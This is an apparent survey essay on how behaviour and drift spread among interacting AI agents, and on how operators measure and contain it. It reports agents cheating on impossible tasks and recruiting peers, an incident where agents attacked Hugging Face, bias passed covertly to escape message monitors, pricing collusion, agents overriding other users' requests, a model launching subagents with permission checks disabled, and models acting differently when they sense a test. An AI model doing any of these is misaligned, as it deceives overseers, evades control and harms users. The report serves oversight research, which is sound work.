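It is uncertain how much of this was due to influence. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared a motive to cheat before they met. The board also gave them useful information as well as an example to follow. Nobody ran the same agents without the board for comparison. The 90 per cent figure covers only agents already active on the board, a small fraction of those that OpenAI launched.

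It is also uncertain whether the agents were within bounds to begin with. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, and peers may then have given it an excuse to do what it was already inclined to do. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring and used models with reduced refusals for these tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

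The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can recruit one another on a large scale, but it does little to show that a system can drift while each agent would have passed its own tests.

### Ideas that spread poorly

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create ideas that agents would pass on. A language model wrote candidate messages, and the team kept and revised those that spread best. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to promote the idea.

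A devotion to whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Gemini 3 Flash. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted any of the ideas when the first agent could reach only one teammate, because that teammate then had to pass the idea on to the others.

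In the other setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the conversation except what they had saved in files. If an agent that has adopted an idea converts each agent it meets with probability p, it must meet more than 1/p others for the idea to keep spreading. For some of the most successful messages, p was 0.55 when the agent had saved the message in a file that the system loaded into its instructions at every start, so two meetings were enough. When the agent had saved it in another file, p was 0.17, mainly because the agent often didn't bring the idea up, and it needed six meetings.

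The content of messages often changed as agents passed them on. In one chain that began with a message about the rights of AI systems, the claims about rights disappeared, but agents kept inviting the next one to join. Content changed less in messages that included a demand for exact copying.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded an agent that had adopted the idea to delete it. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Their messages came from one method and targeted mainly two models, so other messages might be more effective. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would spread in real groups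 of agents.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that behaviours spread weakly between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked through posts on Moltbook, an online forum that drew tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak. They found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea but no sign of a very successful one. Their own method also failed on a local copy of the forum, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message.

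*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined more generally whether Moltbook's agents influence one another. The agents interacted a great deal but mostly continued to behave as they had before. No agent remained influential for long, and no shared points of reference lasted.

Moltbook is an imperfect test because many of its agents may not have acted independently. *Interaction-emergent risks in closed multi-agent systems* (Myers, 2026) cites a single study's estimate that 54.8 per cent of the agents showed signs of human coordination and only 15.3 per cent were autonomous. If the estimate is right, people may have produced some of the apparent influence between agents, or obscured real influence between them.

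### Transmission without a visible message

A warning or a filter works only if the agent or the operator can recognize what is spreading. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bias could spread without being mentioned. They relied on the fact that a language model may associate an arbitrary number with an unrelated concept. For example, an instruction to love the number 613 made the small model Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

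The researchers gave such an instruction to the first of six agents, told it to share its love of the number, and let each agent talk to the next. They discarded the few conversations that named the animal. They also ran the experiment with random numbers as a control, because talking about any number could change the answers.

On average across ten chosen numbers, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. The factor fell to 6.3 for the second agent and 2.1 for the sixth. At the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

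The effect on honesty was much smaller. In chains of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the first agent more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. The third agent correctly answered 74.2 per cent of questions about common misconceptions in the first case and 73.8 per cent in the second. The model scored 78.7 per cent without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy more than the hidden bias did.

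The transmission is weak and fades at each step. A chain of different models should also interrupt it, because each model has its own associations. The result matters mainly because an operator who read every message would see only agents discussing a number.

### When spread is strong

Behaviours have mostly spread strongly where they solved a problem the recipient already had. Honest code could not pass in Vaid's experiments, honest solutions were scarce in the chains where cheats persisted, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. A devotion to whales, by contrast, does not help an agent write code. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with tasks spread ideas less than idle ones, usually because an agent that had adopted an idea focused on its task and did not pass the idea on.

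This pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and no study has varied usefulness alone. In the closest experiment, Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, which gave agents less reason to try to pass it. Copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent with GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent with Luna.

The timing of a warning also matters. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat and an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* likewise found that beliefs were harder to dislodge than to prevent. A population can therefore keep a behaviour under conditions that would have stopped it from taking hold, much as the naming-game populations kept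 a convention until enough committed agents opposed it.

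## How drift can be measured when no component raises an alarm

Suppose an insurer uses 50 agents to assess claims, and it scores each agent's generosity every day. An agent's score normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an alarm sounds if the score rises above 2 or falls below -2. Then the average score of every agent rises by 0.5.

Few individual scores stand out. Before the change, 2.3 agents crossed the limit by chance on an average day, and afterwards 3.7 did. The daily number of alarms already had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an operator would hardly notice the increase.

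The average of all 50 scores is more informative than any single score. If the agents' noise is independent, this average has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 1/√50, or 0.14, so a shift of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard errors. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to 0.34 and the same shift is only about 1.5 standard errors. An alarm set at two standard errors would detect the change on 94 per cent of days if the noise is independent, but on only 29 per cent if it is correlated.

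Even with a thousand correlated agents, the shift would be only 1.6 standard errors. Averaging over six days would raise it to 3.6, but only if the noise is independent from day to day, and a storm may bring unusual claims for weeks. An operator who assumed the agents were independent and set the alarm at 0.28 would get a false alarm on about 41 per cent of ordinary days.

A tester also cannot identify the cause of a shift from the average alone, because a change in the claims could move all 50 agents without any interaction. To attribute the shift to interaction, the tester has to change how the agents interact and check whether the shift changes.

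### The same task alone and together

The most direct test compares a group with a single agent on the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) did this in four environments where simulated users shared resources, such as a budget or a group food order. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. The study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and group outcomes were worse with separate agents in all four environments. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. These problems varied considerably between models and environments, so a result for one combination does not reliably predict the result for another.

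This comparison measures the total effect of switching to a group, but it doesn't isolate which part of the switch is responsible. An agent that serves everyone has nobody to coordinate with and no single user to favour. A third condition, in which separate agents work without contact and a program combines their results, would help separate these two factors. The difference between that condition and the full group is the effect of interaction.

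Unequal resources can also distort the result. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, for example, part of the coordinated agents' advantage came from using about four times as many tokens.

The test can only detect a change in what it scores. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 with a single agent and 93.3 with several, according to jc-aiwiki. The organisations that Shen and colleagues studied also beat single agents on the business score, but a tester who recorded only that score would have missed the drop in ethics.

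### Repeated runs with harmless changes

A tester can also run the same group many times, changing details that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the agents. The divergence slope used for the policy committees can summarize how quickly these runs separate. But repetition alone does not reveal a bias that leads every run to the same outcome, as the naming game showed.

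Detecting a rare outcome takes many runs. If an outcome occurs in a share q of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If it occurs 5 per cent of the time, ten runs give a 40 per cent chance of seeing it and 59 runs give a 95 per cent chance. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model in its server conflict, which gave a 95 per cent chance of seeing any given ending that occurs in one episode in 40, but these could have taken up to 480 hours per model.

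Reruns are also a useful control when testing a remedy, because a group that failed once may succeed the next time by luck. Paliskara and colleagues therefore compared their remedy for failed food orders with simply rerunning the orders.

### Freezing a component or cutting a link

Neither test identifies which components are causing the drift. A tester can investigate this by replacing a component with a frozen version, whose output no longer changes. For example, the two essay-marking models with a coupling of 0.5 and limited outputs both settled at a deviation of 0.50. If the tester freezes the second model at a deviation of zero, its intended behaviour, the first also returns to zero, so its drift depended on the second.

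But if the tester freezes the second model at its current output of 0.50, the first stays at 0.50, so the test shows no change. The frozen version should therefore come from before the drift began. With language-model agents, this means saving their memories and contexts as well as the models.

A tester can measure a component's gain by replacing the other component with a script that holds the input constant until the output settles. The test also shows the direction of the response, which the small-gain condition leaves out. Because the script cannot react to the output, the tester can predict an instability this way but not how far the real pair would drift.

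Cutting a link breaks a loop but leaves both components running. Suppose the same pair has no output limits, and the first model starts with a deviation of zero and the second with a deviation of 1. If the second no longer receives the first's output, its deviation falls by 40 per cent at every step. The first model's deviation rises to 0.6 and then fades. With both links in place, the disturbance would keep growing.

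The result is harder to interpret when cutting a link between components changes nothing. If a system contains two unstable pairs, cutting a link in one pair leaves the other growing by 10 per cent a step. A tester who cut one link at a time and watched only the total might conclude that no link mattered. Cutting off agents' private messages also won't isolate them if they have another channel, such as the public listings in the pricing game that Anthropic ran.

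### Adding components one at a time

Some systems become unstable only above a certain size. A tester can look for that threshold by gradually enlarging the group and measuring how quickly it recovers from a small disturbance, because recovery slows as the group approaches the threshold. The table shows this for identical essay markers that all influence one another with a strength of 0.05, after a tester moves them all by the same small amount.

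| Models | Deviation left after one step | Steps to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1.05 | grows |

The second column rises by 0.05 with each added model. A tester who stopped at six models could extend the line and predict that recovery would fail at nine, without building an unstable system. The prediction requires every new model to have the same links as the others. The disturbance must also affect all the models, because differences between them die away quickly whatever the size of the group.

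Other thresholds come from shared equipment and would not appear in a recovery test. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes teams of agents at Anthropic that at first shared one machine. At about 100 agents, the developers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They later gave each agent its own virtual machine and ran 1,000 agents together.

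The effect of adding components can also reverse. In the pricing experiments with DeepSeek-R1, prices peaked with three sellers, so testing only the smallest and largest groups would have missed the peak.

### Tracking the whole group

An operator can't keep cutting links in a system that people are using, but can track quantities that describe the whole group, such as price. If the Amazon textbook's price began near $135, an alarm set at $1,000 would have sounded after nine rounds of repricing, more than 40 rounds before the peak. An alarm set for three successive rises of more than 20 per cent would have sounded after three rounds.

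Diversity is a useful measure when agents choose among options. If pᵢ is the share of agents that choose option i, the *effective number* of options in use is 1/Σpᵢ². Ten equally popular options give an effective number of 10. If 90 per cent of the agents choose one option and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the effective number falls to 1.2, even though every agent's choice is still permissible.

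No single statistic is enough to detect every kind of drift. If all 50 claims agents become more generous by 0.5, their average score shifts but the variance between them doesn't change. If half become more generous by 0.5 and half become stricter by 0.5, the average stays the same and the variance rises from 1 to 1.25. Assuming independent noise, that rise is about 1.2 standard errors, so it would probably not be detectable from one day's scores.

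A tester can measure drift toward false beliefs by tracking how claims spread. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers between rounds. The method splits each answer into claims and counts those that are both wrong and unsupported. The reproduction number for these claims was 1.08, and it reached 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the links. Both are above 1, the threshold for growth, but 1.08 is so close to it that six agents and five rounds provide only weak evidence of slow growth rather than slow decline.

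Group measures are needed even when every individual action is checked. In the 1,000-agent run that Martin describes, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed every action offline. Checks like these can catch a forbidden command, but a group can also drift through actions that are all allowed.

### Choosing a baseline

A group may also change because it has found a better way to work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written under a researcher's direction. In November, the team of 1,000 reproduced the result without a researcher directing it. According to Martin, it used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. A monitor that treated the September team's behaviour as normal would have reported a large change.

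The developers could tell this was an improvement because the programming language Lean checks every step of a proof. Most tasks have no such checker, so a tester can instead insert cases with known answers into the group's work or have people assess a sample. Both methods measure drift from the intended result rather than from past behaviour.

Agreement among the agents does not provide such a baseline. Jamshidi measures each agent's drift as the difference in meaning between its answers in successive rounds, and warns that a low value can mean the agents have converged on a shared error. Stability itself can be the fault, as it was with prices in the simulated Nepalese town.

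If an operator uses past behaviour as the baseline, the choice of period matters. A baseline from the group's first days includes any problem that existed from the start, such as the sepsis teams' poor results. A baseline that moves forward every week can hide slow drift. If the 50 claims agents became more generous by 0.02 a week, no comparison with the previous week would detect it, but after 25 weeks the shift would be 0.5.

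### The Agent Stability Index

The Agent Stability Index, which Rath proposed in *Agent Drift* in January 2026, combines 12 measures into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group of measures | Weight | What they compare over time |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of outputs, reasoning steps, accuracy of stated confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice, order and settings of tools |
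| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, messages needed for a handoff, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results. It uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and covers a window of 50 interactions at a time. Rath counts a system as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

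With these weights, the index is not very sensitive to interaction. If coordination between the agents fell to zero while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. The alarm would not sound, because it requires a value below 0.75. Rath's simulated systems started at about 0.94. If all four groups began at that level and only coordination worsened, the coordination score would have to fall to 0.18 before the index reached 0.75. Rath does not derive the threshold, and uses 0.85 and 0.70 for other purposes in the same paper.

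The index also counts agreement as stability, so it would tend to rise as agents adopted the same cheat or settled on the same wrong answer. A useful adaptation could lower it, since the 1,000-agent team's much shorter proof would count as a change in output length. The separate measures may still help an operator decide where to look, as long as someone also checks the results of the work.

The paper's widely repeated figures come from simulations, not from observed deployments. The best known is a 42 per cent fall in task success, from 87.3 per cent in stable systems to 50.6 per cent in drifting ones. Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelling the agents on the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The periods of 3 to 18 months are simulated too, although the paper's limitations section refers to "observation windows" and to data from financial services, which wrongly suggests that Rath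 observed real systems. The claim that tests of fewer than 50 turns catch only a quarter of drift cases also comes from the simulations.

Some of the comparisons are also partly circular. Rath used the index to sort systems into stable and drifting ones, then reported that the drifting ones needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for the stable ones. But the rate of human intervention is one of the index's 12 measures, so systems that needed more intervention were already more likely to be classed as drifting. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, but the size of the effect in real systems remains unmeasured.

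### Group tests in developers' system cards

Anthropic's system cards now include tests of several agents working together, but these mostly measure capability. In July 2026, Anthropic listed multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities it had tested in Claude Opus 5. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a multi-agent section that includes a group version of a test called ProgramBench. No heading in the alignment chapter refers to groups of agents.

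That card does report that Mythos 5.1, when monitored in Anthropic's own use, very rarely launched subagents with their permission checks disabled. Together with other workarounds, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, one agent that produced 100 outputs would probably have no such cases, but a team of 1,000 such agents would have about ten.

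The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 may go further and test groups of agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card by Mowshowitz (2026), lists a section on alignment titled "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests such a test. Outside the system cards, Paliskara and colleagues have released three of their four environments as MAMUBench, a benchmark that any developer can use to compare separate agents with a single one.

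A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the model's card gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. These audits did not specifically test groups, but the problem could be worse in group tests with frozen or scripted partners, which may be easy to recognize as artificial.

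## What keeps an ensemble stable and who is responsible for it

A safeguard that stops one kind of drift can make another kind worse, so an operator has to know which mechanism is causing the drift before choosing a remedy. Most remedies also reduce speed, flexibility or coordination.

### Weaker links and slower updates

In a group where every model reads every other, each new member adds links and raises the loop gain. An operator can prevent this by limiting how many others each model reads. Suppose each essay marker picks up the deviations of only seven others, each at a strength of 0.05. Each step then multiplies a deviation they all share by 0.6 + 7 × 0.05, or 0.95, whether there are ten markers or a thousand.

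*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system with a limit of this kind. Agents post messages to a shared store, and each search of the store returns a fixed number of messages regardless of group size. With equal computing power, these agents did better than groups that used all-to-all debate, a central coordinator or no communication. The method worked with up to 128 agents, and it kept working when some were lost midway because their messages stayed in the store. The experiments measured success on tasks, not drift. Agents also don't see messages that their searches leave out, and a popular mistake could stay near the top of the results because messages rank higher when other agents have cited them often.

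Rate limits restrict how often an agent acts. They suit cases like Anthropic's job queue, which agents flooded with requests. Reid and colleagues recommend quotas, prices or rationing for shared resources, and argue that voluntary restraint will not last, because a company whose agents hold back loses out to companies whose agents don't. However, a fixed quota makes an agent with an urgent need wait like the rest.

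Slower updates help when retrained models overshoot, as the traffic apps did, but the steps have to shrink as more models join. With 100 apps, a step of 0.04 is just small enough to keep the ensemble stable. At that step, an app with an error specific to its own forecast removes only 4 per cent of the error at each retraining and needs 17 retrainings to halve it.

Staggering the updates can stop the drift without smaller steps. If the three traffic apps all start 1 minute too high and retrain in turn, each using the delay measured after the previous app's change, the largest error after three rounds is 0.18 minutes. If they retrain together, the error is 1.7 minutes and growing. In this example, taking turns works for any number of apps, but it is slow. If each app needs a week of new traffic data, retraining 100 apps once takes almost two years. Neither method stops the drift when predictions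 push the outcome in their own direction.

Reid and colleagues propose, but did not test, mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its action in markets, to give people time to respond and to damp feedback. Delays would slow a loop in which each response reinforces the last. But the drafter and reviewer, which corrected each other, became unstable when each received the other's state two steps late. A mandatory delay could also destabilize a market that was correcting itself.

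### Memory, outside references and halts

Shimao and colleagues found that shorter memories reduced divergence in the committees they tested, but they did not check whether the committees' decisions improved. An agent with a short memory may lose evidence that it still needs. Replacing old messages with a summary saves some of that evidence, but the summary may weaken a restriction that the original messages stated clearly.

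An outside reference, such as fresh data or a human decision, pulls a system back towards its intended state. How much correction it needs depends on how fast the drift grows. When the essay markers' shared deviation grows by 10 per cent a step, a person who reviews them every ten steps has to remove at least 61 per cent of it each time to stop it growing. Reviewing every five steps lowers this to 38 per cent but doubles the number of reviews. The reviews don't change the loop gain, so the drift resumes if they stop.

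Because human attention is limited, Reid and colleagues suggest capping reviewers' workload and slowing the agents when reviewers exceed the cap. They also suggest inserting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Once reviewers find a problem, the correction has to reach whatever is sustaining the drift. In the AI Village, correcting the agents in conversation did not work because their saved files and memories sustained their belief in the invented contact list.

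A trading halt interrupts a feedback loop without changing the rules that produced it. Prices began to recover after a brief halt in the 2010 crash, but we can't tell from one event how much the halt contributed. Reid and colleagues propose automatic halts in stages, from limits on how fast agents can act to a pause of the whole system. They want the thresholds kept secret so that agents can't learn to exploit them. Secrecy would make halts harder to plan for, and every false alarm would block legitimate transactions.

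### Carrying constraints into every sub-task

Constraints can get lost when a manager agent divides up a job, and the remedy is to attach them to every handoff. The strongest evidence is the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which restoring the full requirement eliminated forbidden actions. Review is a weaker substitute. Shen and colleagues report that simple review did not close the ethics gap between organisations of agents and single agents.

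Reid and colleagues recommend *structured handoffs*, in which agents fill in a form instead of writing free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate description that doesn't mention the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would see that those two fields were empty and ask for the missing details.

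A form protects only the constraints its designers thought to include, and two organisations may still read a field such as "deadline" differently. Xu and colleagues found that passing restrictions down can also leave agents unable to finish their tasks.

### Mixing different models

Different models are less likely to all make the same mistake, and in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, some differences between sellers also weakened collusion. But diversity can make a committee less predictable, as it did when Shimao and colleagues mixed models without giving them roles. Across their 12 scenarios, the committee whose members all used the same model and had no roles usually diverged least.

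The uniform committee may be steady but inaccurate, because its five copies may agree on the same wrong answer every time. The benefit of diversity comes from separate judgements, while the extra divergence appears as the models respond to one another, so it is reasonable to have different models answer once before they see one another's answers, and then combine the results. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of blind voting. Shimao and colleagues found that a single independent judgement was often less fragile than deliberation, although they tested this with copies of one model, not with a mixture.

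Blind voting also prevents agents from sharing facts, so it would fail on a hidden-profile task, where the decisive facts are scattered among the members.

A mixture of models also does not reliably stop a false belief from spreading. The agents that searched for the invented contact list in the AI Village ran on models from more than one company.

### Contracts between components

Engineers use *assume-guarantee contracts* to reason about a system from its parts. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) defines a contract as assumptions about a component's input and guarantees about its output when those assumptions hold. For example, a purchasing agent's contract might guarantee that it orders at most 100 units if the forecast it receives is at most 1,000.

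In a chain, every output is acceptable if the first input is acceptable and each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. In a loop, the same reasoning can be circular. Suppose two models each copy the risk score that the other reports, and acceptable scores run from 0 to 10. Each model satisfies the contract that if it receives an acceptable score, it sends an acceptable score. If both scores are 50, neither model has broken its contract, because neither received an acceptable score. The contracts guarantee only that the two scores are either both acceptable or both unacceptable.

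The argument needs a starting point and an order in time. If both scores start between 0 and 10, and each model copies the score the other sent one step earlier, then both scores are in that range at the first step, and so at every later step.

Without the time lag, a good starting point may not be enough to keep the ensemble stable. Let x and y start at zero and change continuously, x at the rate √y and y at the rate √x. Each stays at zero for as long as the other does. But x = y = t²/4 also solves both equations, so x and y can leave zero together without either moving first. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) refers to a similar example to explain why guarantees about components do not directly prove that the whole is safe.

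According to *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022), components in a chain need to satisfy their contracts only weakly, but components in a feedback loop must satisfy them strongly, which means that each guarantee lasts slightly longer than the assumption it depends on. A delay between messages can provide this extra time.

A valid contract about ranges doesn't ensure that a system returns to its intended state, as the example of the essay markers with limited outputs showed. A contract can instead limit a component's gain. If one component has a gain of at most 2 and the other at most 0.4, the product is at most 0.8. This is below 1, so the pair meets the small-gain condition even though the first component may double its input.

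*Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) points out that finding suitable contracts is harder than using them, especially when components form a loop. Its method is for weakly coupled linear systems. A program can reject a language model's output if a number is out of range or a form field is empty, but it can't guarantee that free text is accurate. Tighter contracts are easier to combine but rule out some useful outputs.

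### When interaction makes a group more reliable

Agents can also correct one another. If five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of error on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. If all five instead rely on the same source and give the same answer in 30 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and adding agents cannot reduce this below 6 per cent. Voting also helps only if each agent is right more often than not. If each is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five independent agents is wrong 68 per cent of the time.

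When agents do different parts of a job, they can't vote on the result, but checking their work may help. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a product that fails if any part contains an error. With ten parts and a 5 per cent chance of error in each, 40 per cent of products fail. If a central checker catches and removes three errors out of four, 12 per cent fail. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the checker is equally likely to catch each one. A reviewer that approves whatever passes the existing tests would protect much less.

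In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors in the record of the work 17.2 times. Central coordination reduced this to 4.4 times. A checker that caught about three in four errors would produce the same reduction.

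These figures cannot refer to failed tasks, because a team could not fail 17 times as often as a single agent that failed a tenth of its tasks. Checking limited the amplification to a factor of 4.4 but did not remove it.

The effect on results depended on the task. Central coordination improved performance by 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, or when the work needed many tools. Kim and colleagues explain that communication uses part of a fixed computing budget.

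Their statistical model chose the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. It is therefore more useful for choosing between a team and a single agent than for predicting how well either will do. AI models have improved since 2025, so the 45 per cent threshold may have changed.

### Agents from different organisations

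Many of these safeguards need someone with authority over the whole group. Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework for Australia's industry department therefore classifies deployments by how much authority the participants share. A single organisation that runs all the agents can change or stop any of them. Several organisations can agree on common rules. In open environments, where agents interact with unknown parties on public infrastructure, there is no common authority, and the framework advises organisations to treat every counterpart as untrusted.

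The framework separates what organisations with common rules agree on from what their shared system enforces. The agreement would define important terms, allocate liability, settle disputes and require members to report incidents. The shared system would verify each agent's identity, keep records that nobody can secretly alter, monitor the whole population and trigger halts. A marketplace can act as the authority. In the fly textbook case, Amazon could monitor both sellers' prices and suspend both listings.

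The agreement would also require joint tests, because a company can't examine another company's agents or install them in its own laboratory. It can build imitations, but the results then depend on its guesses. Joint tests are more realistic, though they may require competitors to reveal how their agents behave.

Some safeguards would have to be compulsory. A company usually has a reason to prevent failures that harm it, but when pricing agents collude, the company profits at its customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to require monitoring for collusion. In general, though, the framework lists possible controls and makes no policy recommendations.

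### Bank guidance on aggregate model risk

Banking supervisors recognized the problem of interacting models before language-model agents existed. In guidance from 2011, US regulators told banks to consider the risk from their models in aggregate as well as individually. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two federal bank regulators jointly replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

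The new guidance keeps the idea of aggregate risk, which it attributes to "interactions and dependencies among models", to shared assumptions, data or methods, and to anything else that could affect several models at once. This covers both feedback and correlated behaviour. The guidance also recommends an inventory with enough information to manage aggregate risk, but does not explain how to measure it.

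However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control them. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would not cover two programs like the booksellers', even if they were unstable together.

The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

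Even for the models the guidance covers, each bank is expected to manage its own. The guidance does not make any bank responsible for how its models interact with those of other banks.

### When nobody owns the ensemble

Suppose two companies each own one of the essay markers, and the pair is unstable because both have a coupling of 0.5. If either company lowered its model's coupling to 0.3, the multiplier would fall from 1.1 to 0.99 and the disturbance would fade. Each company can therefore truthfully say that the other could have prevented the drift, and each would prefer that the other change its model.

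With more owners, it may be impossible for any one of them to prevent instability. If twelve companies each own a marker, and all the markers influence one another with a strength of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.15. If one company withdraws its model, the multiplier falls to 1.10, which is still above 1. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*, where harm results from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Better records would therefore not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations assign responsibility by role in advance, but this works only among those that have agreed to it.

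*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of authority. A person who authorizes an agent to make a deal is responsible for that deal, but nobody authorizes the going price or standard term that thousands of agents settle on. Baronchelli, who co-wrote the naming-game study, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes across platforms. He would prefer to divide powers among several institutions, as markets do.

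People may not know they have a reason to complain. Baronchelli describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded items for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and $38 when a weaker one did. Yet employees whose agents ran on the weaker model rated their deals as fair about as often as the others did, because they could not see what a stronger agent would have achieved.

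Reid and colleagues point out that when a failure spreads across several platforms, no operator can stop it alone, and no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint response. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if stopping the failure caused losses.
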